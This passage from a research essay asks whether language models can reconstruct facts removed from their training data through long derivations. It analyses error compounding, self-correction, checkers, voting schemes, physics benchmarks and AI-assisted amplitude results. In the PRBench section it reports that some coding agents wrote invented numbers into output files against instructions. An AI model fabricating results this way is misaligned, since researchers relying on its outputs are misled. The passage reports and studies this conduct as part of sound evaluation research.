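Phan and colleagues found that models hardly ever recovered when their own reasoning had reached a wrong conclusion. They reported recovery in at most 1.9% of all problems, but that total includes problems where the reasoning was right. Their figures imply that when the reasoning was wrong, the models gave a correct final answer 0% to 11% of the time, depending on the model and the problem set. That is still far below the rate for inserted slips.

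Other measurements of natural errors are similar. Tsui showed models errors they had failed to correct in their own work, but presented the errors as someone else's. The models then corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. *REIN* (2026) describes a model that drafts an answer, reflects on it and then gives a final answer or declines to. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). Unlike the models of 2023, this one corrected more answers than it spoiled, but it left most of its errors uncorrected.

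Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what eight reasoning models did after reaching a first answer. More than 90% of the models' reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The share of corrections is low partly because many first answers are already right. The reflections raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. If a model's first answer is right 75% of the time, a gain of 3 points means that reflection corrected, on net, about one in eight wrong answers.

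All these figures exclude errors that a model corrects before it reaches an answer, which matter most in a long derivation. *FoE* (2026) classified how models dealt with errors at different stages of their reasoning. In the first solution, 67.1% of the cases were true corrections. In later solutions, 64.2% were fake corrections and 31.1% were refusals to correct, which leaves less than 5% as true corrections. A model may therefore correct many errors while writing its first solution but few of those that remain afterward.

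Better prompting might help when self-correction fails. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that explicitly asking for richer reflection fixed 69.3% of cases in which self-correction had previously failed. The test covered only those failures, so it doesn't show how many right answers the same request would spoil. Training models to correct themselves doesn't always work either. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), models trained on artificial errors in multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles, each followed by a correction, did not learn to do so.

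### A two-state model of repair

Miranda suggests modelling a system that can recover as a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a derivation that is on track goes wrong with probability $e$, and one that is off track returns with probability $r$, the repair rate. The limit that Dziri and colleagues derived for repeated operations describes the same process, except that $r$ includes deliberate repair as well as luck. For a derivation that starts on track, the chance $s_n$ of being on track after $n$ steps is

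$$s_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The second term shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the chance of being on track settles at $r/(e+r)$, where errors and repairs balance. With $e = 0.01$ and $r = 0.05$, the chance after 100 steps is about 83%, compared with 37% without repair. After 1,000 steps it is still 83%, compared with about 0.004% without repair.

A repair rate of 5% is modest, since an error stands for 20 steps on average before the language model fixes it. If the error model fits real derivations, distance alone does not protect a filtered fact from a language model that can repair its errors. Very high reliability is harder to reach. To settle at 99% reliability with $e = 0.01$, the language model would need a repair rate of 99%, fixing errors almost immediately.

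The formula can overestimate the benefit of repeated reflection. With the figures from *REIN*, $e = 0.009$ and $r = 0.11$ per round, it predicts that repeated reflection will bring accuracy to 92%. But the drafts that are still wrong after one round probably contain errors the model can't detect, so a second round is unlikely to fix another 11% of them.

### Errors that look right

The most important assumption in the two-state model is that every error has the same chance of repair. An error that looks plausible may have almost none. Suppose that a bullet of mass $m$ and speed $v$ lodges in a hanging block of mass $M$, and a derivation needs the speed $V$ of the two just afterwards. Conservation of momentum gives

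$$V = \frac{m}{m+M}\,v$$

A model that assumes instead that kinetic energy is conserved gets

$$V = v\,\sqrt{\frac{m}{m+M}}$$

Suppose a model calculates the speed of a block after a bullet lodges in it, and wrongly assumes that the collision conserves kinetic energy. For a 10-gram bullet at 300 metres per second and a one-kilogram block, it gets about 30 metres per second instead of about 3. The wrong formula still has the right units, and it correctly predicts that a block with no mass would move at the bullet's original speed and that an extremely heavy one would barely move. Repeating the algebra would only produce the same formula. To find the error, the model has to check whether the collision conserves kinetic energy, and a model that thought to check this would probably not have made the mistake.

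Some evidence suggests that conceptual errors like this are the hardest to remove. In *Reason, Reward, Refine*, Jaiswal, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained small models on ordinary physics problems. During training, GPT-4o compared each solution with a correct one, identified the first error and gave feedback suited to its type. In the best case for each type, the share of wrong answers with a calculation error fell from 56.9% to 23.5%, but the share with a conceptual error fell only from 89.7% to 68.7%.

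Even a small share of errors that the model cannot detect restores exponential decay. The last row of the table assumes that one error in ten is never repaired and that the model repairs the rest at the usual rate.

| Assumption, with $e = 0.01$ | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| All errors repairable, $r = 0.05$ | 83% | 83% | 83% |
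| One error in ten never repaired | 77% | 31% | 0.6% |

For long chains, the rate of unrepaired errors matters much more than the total error rate. A model that makes mostly arithmetic slips could complete very long derivations, while one that makes a few conceptual errors might seem just as reliable over 100 steps but fail at 5,000.

The other assumptions also make repair look easier than it is. A model that finds an error 40 lines back has to redo every later line that depends on it, but the two-state model counts this as one step. An error in the last few lines may stand because the derivation ends before the model notices it. Self-conditioning can also lower the repair rate after an error, although thinking removed that effect in the running-sum task. And a review can introduce new errors, as GPT-4's did in 2023.

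Outside pure reasoning, some errors are permanent. *SecondChance* (2026) examined AI agents that use software tools. A state-by-state analysis of 30 runs found nine errors that could not be undone once the agent had acted and 14 that could still be fixed at the end of the run. Even when a fix was known to exist and the agent had a plan to help it, the best model completed only 54% of the recoveries on two of the benchmarks. Errors in a written derivation are never permanent in this way, because a model can always rewrite a line if it knows which one to rewrite.

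### Checked steps with local retries

A system can check each step before continuing, rather than rely on the model to notice errors later. Liu and colleagues analyse a simple version in which the model attempts a step and a checker accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the model tries again from the last accepted state, up to $R$ times, and the system gives up if the checker rejects every attempt. The system adds each accepted step to the derivation and never reconsiders it.

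It may seem that more retries would make the accepted steps more accurate, but they don't. Suppose that out of 1,000 attempts at a step, the checker would accept 495 right ones and 5 wrong ones and reject the other 500. Then 1% of accepted attempts are wrong, whether the system accepts its first attempt or its tenth. In general, if the checker rejects an attempt with probability $\rho$, and an attempt is both wrong and accepted with probability $w$, the error rate among accepted steps is

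$$\alpha = \frac{w}{1-\rho}$$

Allowing more retries reduces the chance $\rho^R$ that the system runs out of attempts, but it does not change $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ requires a better model or a checker with higher precision, meaning that a larger share of what it accepts is right.

A derivation of $N$ steps succeeds if, at every step, some attempt passes and the accepted attempt is right. If $\rho$ and $\alpha$ are upper limits that hold at every step reached without an error, then

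$$P(\text{all } N \text{ steps correct}) \ge \left[(1-\rho^R)(1-\alpha)\right]^N$$

In the paper's hypothetical example, a derivation has 100 steps, the checker rejects half of all attempts, and at most 0.02% of accepted steps are wrong. With up to 12 attempts per step, the chance of success is above 95.6%. The system could need up to 1,200 attempts but would use fewer than 200 on average.

This is the same $p^n$ formula, with the error rate among accepted steps replacing the model's own error rate. The tolerable $\alpha$ therefore shrinks roughly as $1/N$. The table gives the largest tolerable $\alpha$ for two levels of success, assuming unlimited retries.

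| Steps | Limit on $\alpha$ for 95% success | Limit on $\alpha$ for 50% success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.51% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.051% | 0.69% |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 0.069% |

A checker can help even if it is far from perfect. Suppose a model's per-step accuracy is 0.99 and the checker accepts every right step but catches 90% of wrong ones. Then $\alpha$ is about 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. If the checker catches only half of the wrong steps, the chance is 60%. Plausible errors are again the main problem, because a checker is most likely to accept them.

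These limits apply to systems that never revisit an accepted step. Liu and colleagues note that a system that can also repair errors later could work with a less precise checker. But their analysis assumes that the checker examines everything the system carries forward. If it checks only the result of a step, an error in the reasoning behind that result can still cause errors in later steps. Liu and colleagues did not test the bound on long chains of dependent steps.

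### How precise checkers are

In formal mathematics, a proof assistant rejects any step that breaks its rules, so almost the only remaining risk is that the formal statement does not mean what its author intended. (*What counts as a step in a scientific derivation* covers machine-checked research mathematics.) Most scientific derivations have no such checker, so a language model usually checks them instead, either the one that produced the derivation or a different one.

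Small models are bad at finding errors in reasoning when simply asked to. In *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning*, Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025) had models with 3 to 8 billion parameters label each step of a logic puzzle as true or false. With ordinary prompting, the models got between 38% and 69% of the labels right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Searching for the set of labels that best fitted the correct final answer raised this to between 91% and 96%. On GSM8K, the same search reached only 61% to 75%.

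The search requires the correct answer, which someone deriving an unknown fact does not have. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the search's labels, and it reached comparable accuracy without seeing the answer. But even 96% accuracy per label is far too low for a 100-step derivation, unless the model being checked makes very few errors.

Model judges also tend to confirm a final answer instead of checking the steps, according to work cited in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026). The paper tests for this by damaging the reasoning in a mathematical solution while leaving the final answer correct, so that a judge can reject the solution only by assessing the reasoning. This matters when a fact has been filtered out of a model's training data, because a judge that relies on knowing the answer is useless if the answer was missing from its own training data too.

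An error can also make later errors look right. If a derivation uses the wrong formula for a bullet hitting a block, the calculation of how high the block swings may follow correctly from that formula even though its answer is wrong. In *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, You, Xue and colleagues judge each step using only premises that have already passed the check. They report that this detects propagated errors that other methods miss.

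### A million steps without an error

If a system has no reliable checker, it can ask the model for the same step several times and use the most common answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used this method to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). The solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system, MAKER, made every one correctly. The reasoning models that Shojaee and colleagues tested began to fail at seven or eight disks.

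MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return one move and the resulting position. The system kept sampling until one answer was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If a single sample is right with probability $p$ and, in the worst case, all wrong samples agree with each other, the right answer wins with probability

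$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

When $p$ is above one half, this approaches 1 quickly as $k$ increases. Over 100 steps, a model with $p = 0.9$ has about a 0.003% chance of making no errors. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to 87%, and requiring a lead of five raises it to 99.8%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. With $p = 0.99$, a lead of four votes would be enough to complete the 20-disk puzzle 99% of the time. MAKER's model made an error about once in a thousand moves, and a lead of three was enough.

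Splitting the task was essential because two samples are less likely to agree on every move when a call makes more moves. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation needed for voting rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. At one error per thousand moves, two 5,000-move samples would almost never match. Starting each call afresh also kept the error rate per move about the same as they added disks in their tests.

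MAKER also discarded any response that was too long or in the wrong format. Such responses were more often wrong, but discarding them helped more by reducing shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should have both been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Without this strict filter, both were wrong on many more. Even with it, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason.

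This result shows that a high error rate need not limit the length of a chain, but the Tower of Hanoi is unusually well suited to the method. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. The position of the disks also sums up all the earlier moves, and few derivations have such a summary. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight from execution and leave insight mostly to future work, though they report that a version that also splits the problem itself has shown promising early results on multiplying large numbers.

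### When every vote shares the error

Voting selects the most common answer, which may be wrong. Suppose a puzzle has 195 steps, and a model is right 99.9% of the time on all but one of them. On the remaining step it is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Without voting, it completes the puzzle 33% of the time. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes practically eliminates errors on the easy steps, but it lowers accuracy on the hard step from 40% to 23%, so the success rate for the whole puzzle also falls to 23%. Requiring a lead of ten votes lowers the success rate to under 2%. This problem can't be detected from the model's average accuracy per step, which is more than 99.5%.

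*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of checkers swap places. With 13 checkers on each side, it takes only 195 moves. The model was given the strategy and made each move in a separate call, as in MAKER. Its error rate was near zero on most moves, but with 12 or more checkers on each side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. On those moves, it usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, for instance by leaving out one checker from a long row of the same colour.

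They call this the "no-recovery bottleneck". A system given only the current position can't detect that an earlier one was wrong, and voting can't help at a step where most votes are wrong. Their alternative, LEAD, first samples the next move several times. If the samples differ, it has the model work out eight moves at a time, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and takes a vote on the move in question. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the puzzle with each method.

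| Method | 11 a side (143 moves) | 12 a side (168 moves) | 13 a side (195 moves) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One move per call | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One move per call, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

Looking ahead seems to help because the difficulty of a step depends on where the model starts. In a larger version of the puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest step right only half the time when it began there, but every time when it began two moves earlier. So splitting a task into the smallest possible steps can remove context that would have prevented an error. The extra context uses more tokens, though. With 13 checkers a side, LEAD used almost five times as many as voting on single moves.

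LEAD looks ahead only when the first samples disagree, so it misses an error that all of them share. This happened often enough with GPT-5.2 at 17 checkers a side that Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of first samples to 70. Taking more samples works only if the model produces the right answer at least occasionally.

Filtering could make shared errors more common in the derivations that matter. If filtering leaves a model without a concept, all of its samples may fill the gap with the same plausible mistake. (Repeating the whole derivation has the same weakness, which *How many steps put a fact out of reach* discusses.) Votes from several models would be more informative. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested had trouble with largely different steps, so the other models could often outvote one model's characteristic mistake. This would work less well if all the developers had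 filtered out the same material.

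## What counts as a step in a scientific derivation

In each of MAKER's million correct moves, the model took the same kind of step, applying a given rule to a given position. A scientific derivation mixes at least four kinds of step, and they fail in different ways.

- A deduction follows from earlier lines by the rules of logic or mathematics, and includes all algebra. A program can check it, at least in principle.
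- A modelling choice settles what to leave out, such as air resistance or the pull of distant planets. Logic can't show that the choice is sound, but a rough estimate of the neglected effect often can.
- A hypothesis adds a premise that nothing already known implies. Scientists can check it only through its consequences.
- A contingent fact, such as the mass of the Moon, has to come from a measurement or a reference work.

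### The maximum mass of a white dwarf

A white dwarf is what remains of a star like the Sun after its nuclear fuel runs out. The pressure of its electrons supports it against gravity. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state (the exclusion principle), so squeezing them together forces some into states of higher momentum, which raises the pressure. This pressure can support the white dwarf only up to a certain mass.

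The table divides the derivation of that mass into nine steps, each about the size of a textbook paragraph. Here $n$ is the number of electrons per unit volume, $p_F$ is the highest momentum among them, $\rho$ is the density, $m$ is the mass inside radius $r$, and $m_H$ is the mass of a hydrogen atom.

| Step | Kind | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Treat the electrons as a cold gas that fills the lowest states | Modelling choice | Compare their heat energy with the highest electron energy |
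| 2. Count the states: $n = p_F^3/(3\pi^2\hbar^3)$ | Deduction | Algebra program |
| 3. Take the electrons to move at nearly the speed of light, $c$ | Modelling choice | Compare $p_F$ with the electron's mass times $c$ |
| 4. Work out the pressure: $P = \frac{1}{4}(3\pi^2)^{1/3}\hbar c\,n^{4/3}$ | Deduction | Algebra program |
| 5. Allow two protons or neutrons per electron: $\rho = 2m_H n$ | Contingent fact | Evidence about what the star is made of |
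| 6. Balance pressure against Newtonian gravity in a sphere that does not rotate: $dP/dr = -Gm\rho/r^2$ | Modelling choice | Estimate the effects of rotation and general relativity |
| 7. Solve for the total mass: $M \approx 0.77\,(\hbar c/G)^{3/2}/m_H^2$ | Deduction | Numerical integration |
| 8. Show that a heavier star cannot balance at any size | Deduction | Algebra program |
| 9. Insert the measured constants: $M$ is about 1.4 times the Sun's mass | Contingent facts | Reference tables |

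Most of the risk comes from the modelling choices. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.999 on each deduction and 0.9 on each modelling choice, and it makes no factual errors. It completes the derivation correctly 73% of the time. Halving its error rate on deductions would add less than one percentage point, whereas halving its error rate on modelling choices would raise its success rate to 85%.

Step 3 shows how such an error can go unnoticed. If a model uses the formula for slow electrons instead, as Ralph Fowler did in his 1926 account of white dwarfs, the equations have a solution for every mass and there is no maximum mass. Each line still follows from the one before, so a proof assistant would accept the whole derivation. The error shows up only when someone puts in numbers. For a star as heavy as the Sun, the formula gives the fastest electrons at the centre a speed of about 1.3 times that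 of light.

A wrong fact can also make a result wrong without anyone noticing. When Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar published his limit on the mass of a white dwarf in 1931, he assumed about 2.5 protons or neutrons per electron instead of 2. The limit falls with the square of that number, so his result of 0.91 solar masses was too low.

The table contains no hypothesis only because it treats the exclusion principle and relativity as retained knowledge. Wolfgang Pauli proposed the exclusion principle in 1925 to explain the structure of atoms. If a filter removed the principle and everything that presupposes it, a model would have to propose it again before step 2. The derivation distance would rise by perhaps one step, but that step could be harder than the other nine combined.

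### A number that no theory fixes

The muon is a heavier relative of the electron, with about 207 times its mass. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles, gives the muon's mass as

$$m_\mu = \frac{y_\mu v}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where $v$ is a constant known from other processes and $y_\mu$ is the strength of the muon's interaction with the Higgs field. The theory does not fix $y_\mu$. Physicists work it out from the measured mass, so using it to derive the mass would be circular. A model could reason from the equations of the Standard Model for a million steps without an error and never reach the number. Unlike the protection that a long derivation gives, this does not weaken as models become more accurate.

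But whether a fact is contingent depends on what else the model knows. Muons decay after 2.2 microseconds on average, and to a good approximation their lifetime is

$$\tau = \frac{192\,\pi^3\hbar^7}{G_F^2\, m_\mu^5\, c^4}$$

where $G_F$ is the strength of the weak force. If the training data still contain the lifetime, and a value of $G_F$ from some other process such as the beta decay of nuclei, a model can solve for the mass and get it right to about one percent. To make the muon's mass contingent, a filter has to remove every measurement that depends on it, just as a filter for Kepler's third law has to remove the table of orbits.

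A model could also guess a formula instead of deriving it. In the early 1980s, Yoshio Koide noticed a simple formula that links the masses of the electron, the muon and the tau, a heavier relative of both, and gives the muon's mass very accurately from the other two. No accepted theory explains the formula, so a model that arrived at it would be making a hypothesis and would need the measured mass to confirm it.

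### Where the first error falls in olympiad physics

For *PHYSELITE*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 11,586 olympiad-level physics problems from students' training materials and gave them to 18 models without tools. Three language models split each solution into steps and graded each step as right, partly right or wrong. The best model, Grok-4.2, got 33.7% of the final answers right. Trained students got 48.5%, counting the best of two or three students' attempts at each problem.

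The first flawed step was, on average, step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, which ran without extended thinking, and about step 1.4 for the weaker open models. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, failed at the first step 96.8% of the time.

Could a single error rate produce these figures? If each of $N$ steps has accuracy $p$, a share $p^N$ of the solutions is flawless. Among the others, the average position of the first error is

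$$\frac{1}{1-p} - \frac{N p^N}{1-p^N}$$

Grok-4.2 completed 21.8% of the problems without a flaw, roughly 30% more than Claude Opus 4.6, which puts Opus at about 17%. Xu and colleagues do not give the average number of steps, $N$, but Opus's two figures together imply that $N$ is about 5.4 and $p$ about 0.72. That length is plausible because their worked examples have five or six steps. These values predict that 7.8% of Opus's flawed solutions go wrong only at the last step. The reported figure is also 7.8%, but it may be a share of all solutions, for which the prediction is 6.5%.

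The formula also explains why Grok-4.2 completed many more problems than Opus although its first errors came at a similar depth. Xu and colleagues treat this as a sign that depth alone does not determine the outcome. With solutions of the same length, Grok's completion rate requires $p$ to be about 0.76, and its first error should then come at step 2.58 on average. A small gain in accuracy per step barely moves the average first error but noticeably raises the number of flawless solutions.

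An error rate of about 28% per step is enough to produce Opus's averages, but the risk may still vary between steps. The leading models' first-step error rate was on average more than 20 percentage points higher in optics than in thermodynamics. A single rate also fits Kimi-K2-Thinking badly. Its first error came at step 1.62 on average, which at a constant error rate would imply that fewer than 1% of its solutions were flawless, yet it got 20.0% of the answers right. Either the judges marked down steps in nearly all of its correct solutions, or its early errors were concentrated in problems it could not set up.

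At 72% accuracy per step, a derivation of 20 such steps would succeed about once in 700 attempts. GPT-5 made roughly one error in 9,800 additions on the running-sum task. The rates differ because the models differ and the olympiad steps are much larger than single additions. One olympiad step may be a whole application of energy conservation. An error rate measured on one kind of step is therefore a very poor guide to the error rate on another.

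Xu and colleagues classified 100 of Opus's wrong answers. In 64, Opus misread the physical situation, chose the wrong law or got the geometry wrong. Another 24 were wrong because of algebraic or numerical mistakes, and most of the rest were incomplete. One problem asked for the thickness of a transparent film, given a graph of the light passing through it. Opus derived the right formula in three correct steps. It then got 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50 because it misread the spacing of the peaks as 10 terahertz instead of 2.35, an error that rechecking the algebra would not have caught.

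Tools help mainly with deductions. On a subset of 400 problems weighted towards numerical answers and equations, letting Opus run Python raised its accuracy by 15 percentage points. This is close to the gain of about 17 points expected on the full set if Python removed nearly all of the algebraic and numerical mistakes.

Length was also a poor guide to difficulty. Four models, including Opus and GPT-5.2, scored more than 10 points higher on the hardest-rated problems than on the medium ones, although the hardest include the longest derivations. Human contestants did worse as the difficulty rating rose. Xu and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models on problems in the style of official competitions, which the hardest problems resemble. If that is right, familiarity can affect scores more than length does, and filtering removes that familiarity.

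### Errors in research physics

Setting up the problem is the main difficulty in research as well. *PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 recent papers from *Physical Review Letters* into tasks that state a goal but not a method. The six models tested could run code but not search the web, and the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 44 out of 100.

For most of the models, about 45–55% of errors came from a wrong concept or formula, 20–30% from calculation, and only 8–13% from the derivation itself. Derivation errors were more common in high-energy physics, where they reached 17% for GPT-5.4 and 23% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Almost two thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's errors, however, were incomplete or unsupported answers, often after it had tried the same derivation several times.

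These shares do not measure compounding, because the designers split each task into fairly independent parts so that one error would not spoil the rest. A research problem not split this way would probably be harder. The low share of derivation errors also doesn't mean that models derive reliably, since a model that starts from the wrong formula may never reach a difficult derivation.

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested the whole chain by giving coding agents 30 physics papers and asking them to write the programs from scratch and reproduce the published numbers. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required a score above 90% on each of four measures. The best agent, running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method, 43% for the code and 21% for the data.

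Some of the decisive errors were tiny. In one task, a missing factor of $i$ in one term turned every entry in the results table into "not a number". In another, the agent left out a routine that re-centres the data, so a laser pulse that should have peaked at time zero peaked 500 femtoseconds earlier, outside the window of interest. The programs usually still ran to the end, so the agents got no signal that anything was wrong.

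Modelling choices led to wrong results that looked even more convincing. One agent had to solve equations in which the particles in an atomic nucleus create the field they move in, but it used a fixed field instead. The calculated size and total binding energy of the nucleus were about right, so checking only those would not have revealed the error. But the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, and the benchmark allowed an error of only 0.5 million.

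Qiu and colleagues found that agents almost never traced strange results to their causes or tested their programs on cases with known answers. Some wrote invented numbers into the output files, against instructions. Like someone deriving an unknown fact, the agents had no access to the correct results, so they had to devise their own checks. In these runs, a good understanding of the method helped little without reliable execution. Stronger models have come out since, and they may check more.

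### New results about gluons and gravitons

Despite these failures, several long derivations have worked. The best documented concern scattering amplitudes, which physicists use to calculate how likely particles are to collide and produce other particles. Gluons, which carry the strong nuclear force, can spin in either of two directions relative to their motion. When exactly one gluon in a collision spins the "minus" way, textbooks give the amplitude as zero in the simplest approximation.

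Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, found an exception to the textbook proof that these amplitudes vanish. The proof relies on a convenient choice of reference direction, which isn't available for certain specially aligned momenta. This alignment requires complex momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. The physicists worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the formula had 32 terms. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the formulas in a special region and conjectured a general one for any number of gluons. Anthropic (2026) adds that a second OpenAI system then independently derived the same formula and proved it after about 12 hours of reasoning.

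The physicists checked the formula by hand against a standard recursion relation, which builds each amplitude from smaller ones, and against several conditions that any correct amplitude must satisfy. A wrong formula would be unlikely to pass all these tests, so they did not have to rely on every line of the 12-hour derivation. Checks on the result, where they exist, can make up for a long and fallible derivation.

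Krys, who wrote a doctoral thesis on such amplitudes, concludes in *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity* that the original doubt about the textbook proof almost certainly came from a human rather than the models. Krys also tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the proof with web search turned off. When asked whether the proof had exceptions, Opus missed this one every time. It found the exception only when Krys said that the proof fails for particular momenta and asked which ones, and in what kind of spacetime. With filtered facts too, a question can contain part of the answer.

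A follow-up paper extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical carriers of gravity, with much less human work on the derivation. The physicists gave GPT-5.2 Pro the gluon paper and asked it to generalise the result. Many of their later prompts were as short as "go ahead". According to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, the model produced 110 pages in about a day, and the physicists then spent three weeks checking them. They sometimes steered the model, and one prompt told it to use the matrix-tree theorem. OpenAI credits the model for this technique, and the model may have brought it up before that prompt.

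Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero*, derive their main formula in two ways. The first uses a symmetry of gravity and assumptions about where the amplitude behaves smoothly. The second does not need those assumptions, and solves a recursion relation equivalent to adding up all the contributing diagrams. Their agreement is strong evidence for the formula, because two different derivations are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

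If a page holds 30 lines, the model wrote about 3,300. To have an even chance of finishing with no errors, it could leave only about one lasting error per 4,800 lines. The model may not have been that accurate, since some lines don't affect the result and it could have corrected errors in others. But for a model with 99% accuracy per line, the usual estimate gives a chance of success of less than one in a hundred trillion. Nobody has reported how many similar attempts failed, so these two papers show that long derivations can succeed but not how often.

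Another case comes closer to deriving a filtered fact. Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI who co-wrote both papers, gave GPT-5 a problem from a paper he had published after the model's training data ended. Latent Space reports that the model failed at first but, after solving an easier textbook problem as a warm-up, reproduced the full result in 11 minutes. OpenAI, apparently describing the same test, identifies the result as a set of hidden symmetries in the equation for a black hole's response to tides, and gives the time as about 18 minutes. A tester who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the model couldn't derive the result, but whoever chose the warm-up knew there was something to find.

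### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI's mathematics results from October 2026 are more informative about failure rates because a rough count of attempts is available. An unreleased model wrote 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, writes that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore made publishable progress on roughly 9% of them.

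*...and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena Project, 2026) reports that about 45% of the papers (around 325) came with proof code that a computer can check. For these papers, the chance of a hidden error does not grow with the number of steps.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). A wrong sign can invalidate every later line that depends on it, and according to the argument from error compounding, this is how long derivations fail. A proof assistant would catch this mistake.

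Three withdrawals out of 722 manuscripts is a very low rate, but it counts only errors that someone found. If ten times as many manuscripts contain a serious error and a typical proof has 200 steps, the rate of lasting errors is still only about one in 5,000 steps. The model's error rate over all attempts could be much higher, because OpenAI chose which manuscripts to release and the model made no publishable progress on about nine problems in ten.

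These results are good evidence that current models can carry out long chains of deduction, especially with a checker, but weaker evidence about derivations in physics or chemistry. A mathematical proof starts from stated axioms and needs no measurements, and a proof assistant can certify all of it. In the white dwarf derivation, a proof assistant could certify steps 2, 4, 7 and 8 but could not check whether the electrons really move at nearly the speed of light.

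### The leap to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot make one kind of step, the leap from experience to axioms. The paper starts from a diagram in one of Albert Einstein's letters, which shows discovery as this leap followed by the deduction of consequences that experience can test. Zahavy considers models good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction.

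Zahavy uses the example of general relativity, arguing that pattern-finding could not have produced it because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was in Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Deduction could not have produced the theory either, because deduction has to start from axioms. Einstein got his central idea by imagining someone falling from a roof and realizing they would feel no gravity. Zahavy concludes that a system trained on text lacks the grounding in physical experience needed for such a thought, and proposes giving AI interactive simulations of the world.

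Zahavy is much more optimistic about models' ability to deduce. A current model could plausibly derive general relativity from the assumptions that Einstein had in 1915. It might also have caught a mistake that delayed the theory by about two years. In 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity.

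The history suggests that some discoveries need more than fitting data, but it is much weaker evidence that a language model could not make them. Zahavy reports no experiment, and the thought experiment with the falling observer fits in a sentence, so it is unclear why a system would need the sensation of falling to think of it. Zahavy also accepts that a model could notice the conflict between Newton's theory and electromagnetism, and counts proposing a field theory of gravity by analogy as deduction. That leaves rather little for the leap to explain. Models trained only on old texts offer a more direct test (see *Whether models reach removed facts by inference*).

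Krys replies differently, though about the gluon paper rather than Zahavy's. Krys says that human scientists also connect existing ideas rather than inventing things from nothing, and that a standard of creativity that excludes what the models did would exclude most doctoral students too. But Krys agrees that people are still better at deciding what to question, and sees no obvious source of data for training models to do this.

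The gluon result partly supports Zahavy, since people raised the doubt and models did most of what followed. But the doubt exposed a missing condition in an old proof rather than adding a new axiom, and Opus needed only a hint to find that condition.

Even if Zahavy is right, the protection for filtered facts is narrow. A filter that removes only one result leaves the axioms in place, and the white dwarf limit can be derived without new ones. The leap matters only if the filter removes a hypothesis and everything built on it, as with the exclusion principle. Even then, a user who already knows the hypothesis could type it into the prompt.

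## Whether models reach removed facts by inference

A clean test of the argument would remove a fact and its short derivations from the training data of a strong reasoning model, then let the model reason at length. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Existing studies differ in what they remove, how many steps the model needs to infer it, and how much reasoning they allow, and all three affect how to interpret a failure. For example, if a model has to answer immediately, its failure doesn't show whether errors would have ruined a long derivation.

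### Filtering experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on unfiltered data and some on data with potentially dangerous biology filtered out. Their strong filter removed 8.4% of the documents from the main phase of training and 9.4% from a shorter final phase. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that experts wrote as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

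A score on this test can be a poor measure of a model's knowledge. Always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the questions right, and O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only enough for the unfiltered ones to reach 50%. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

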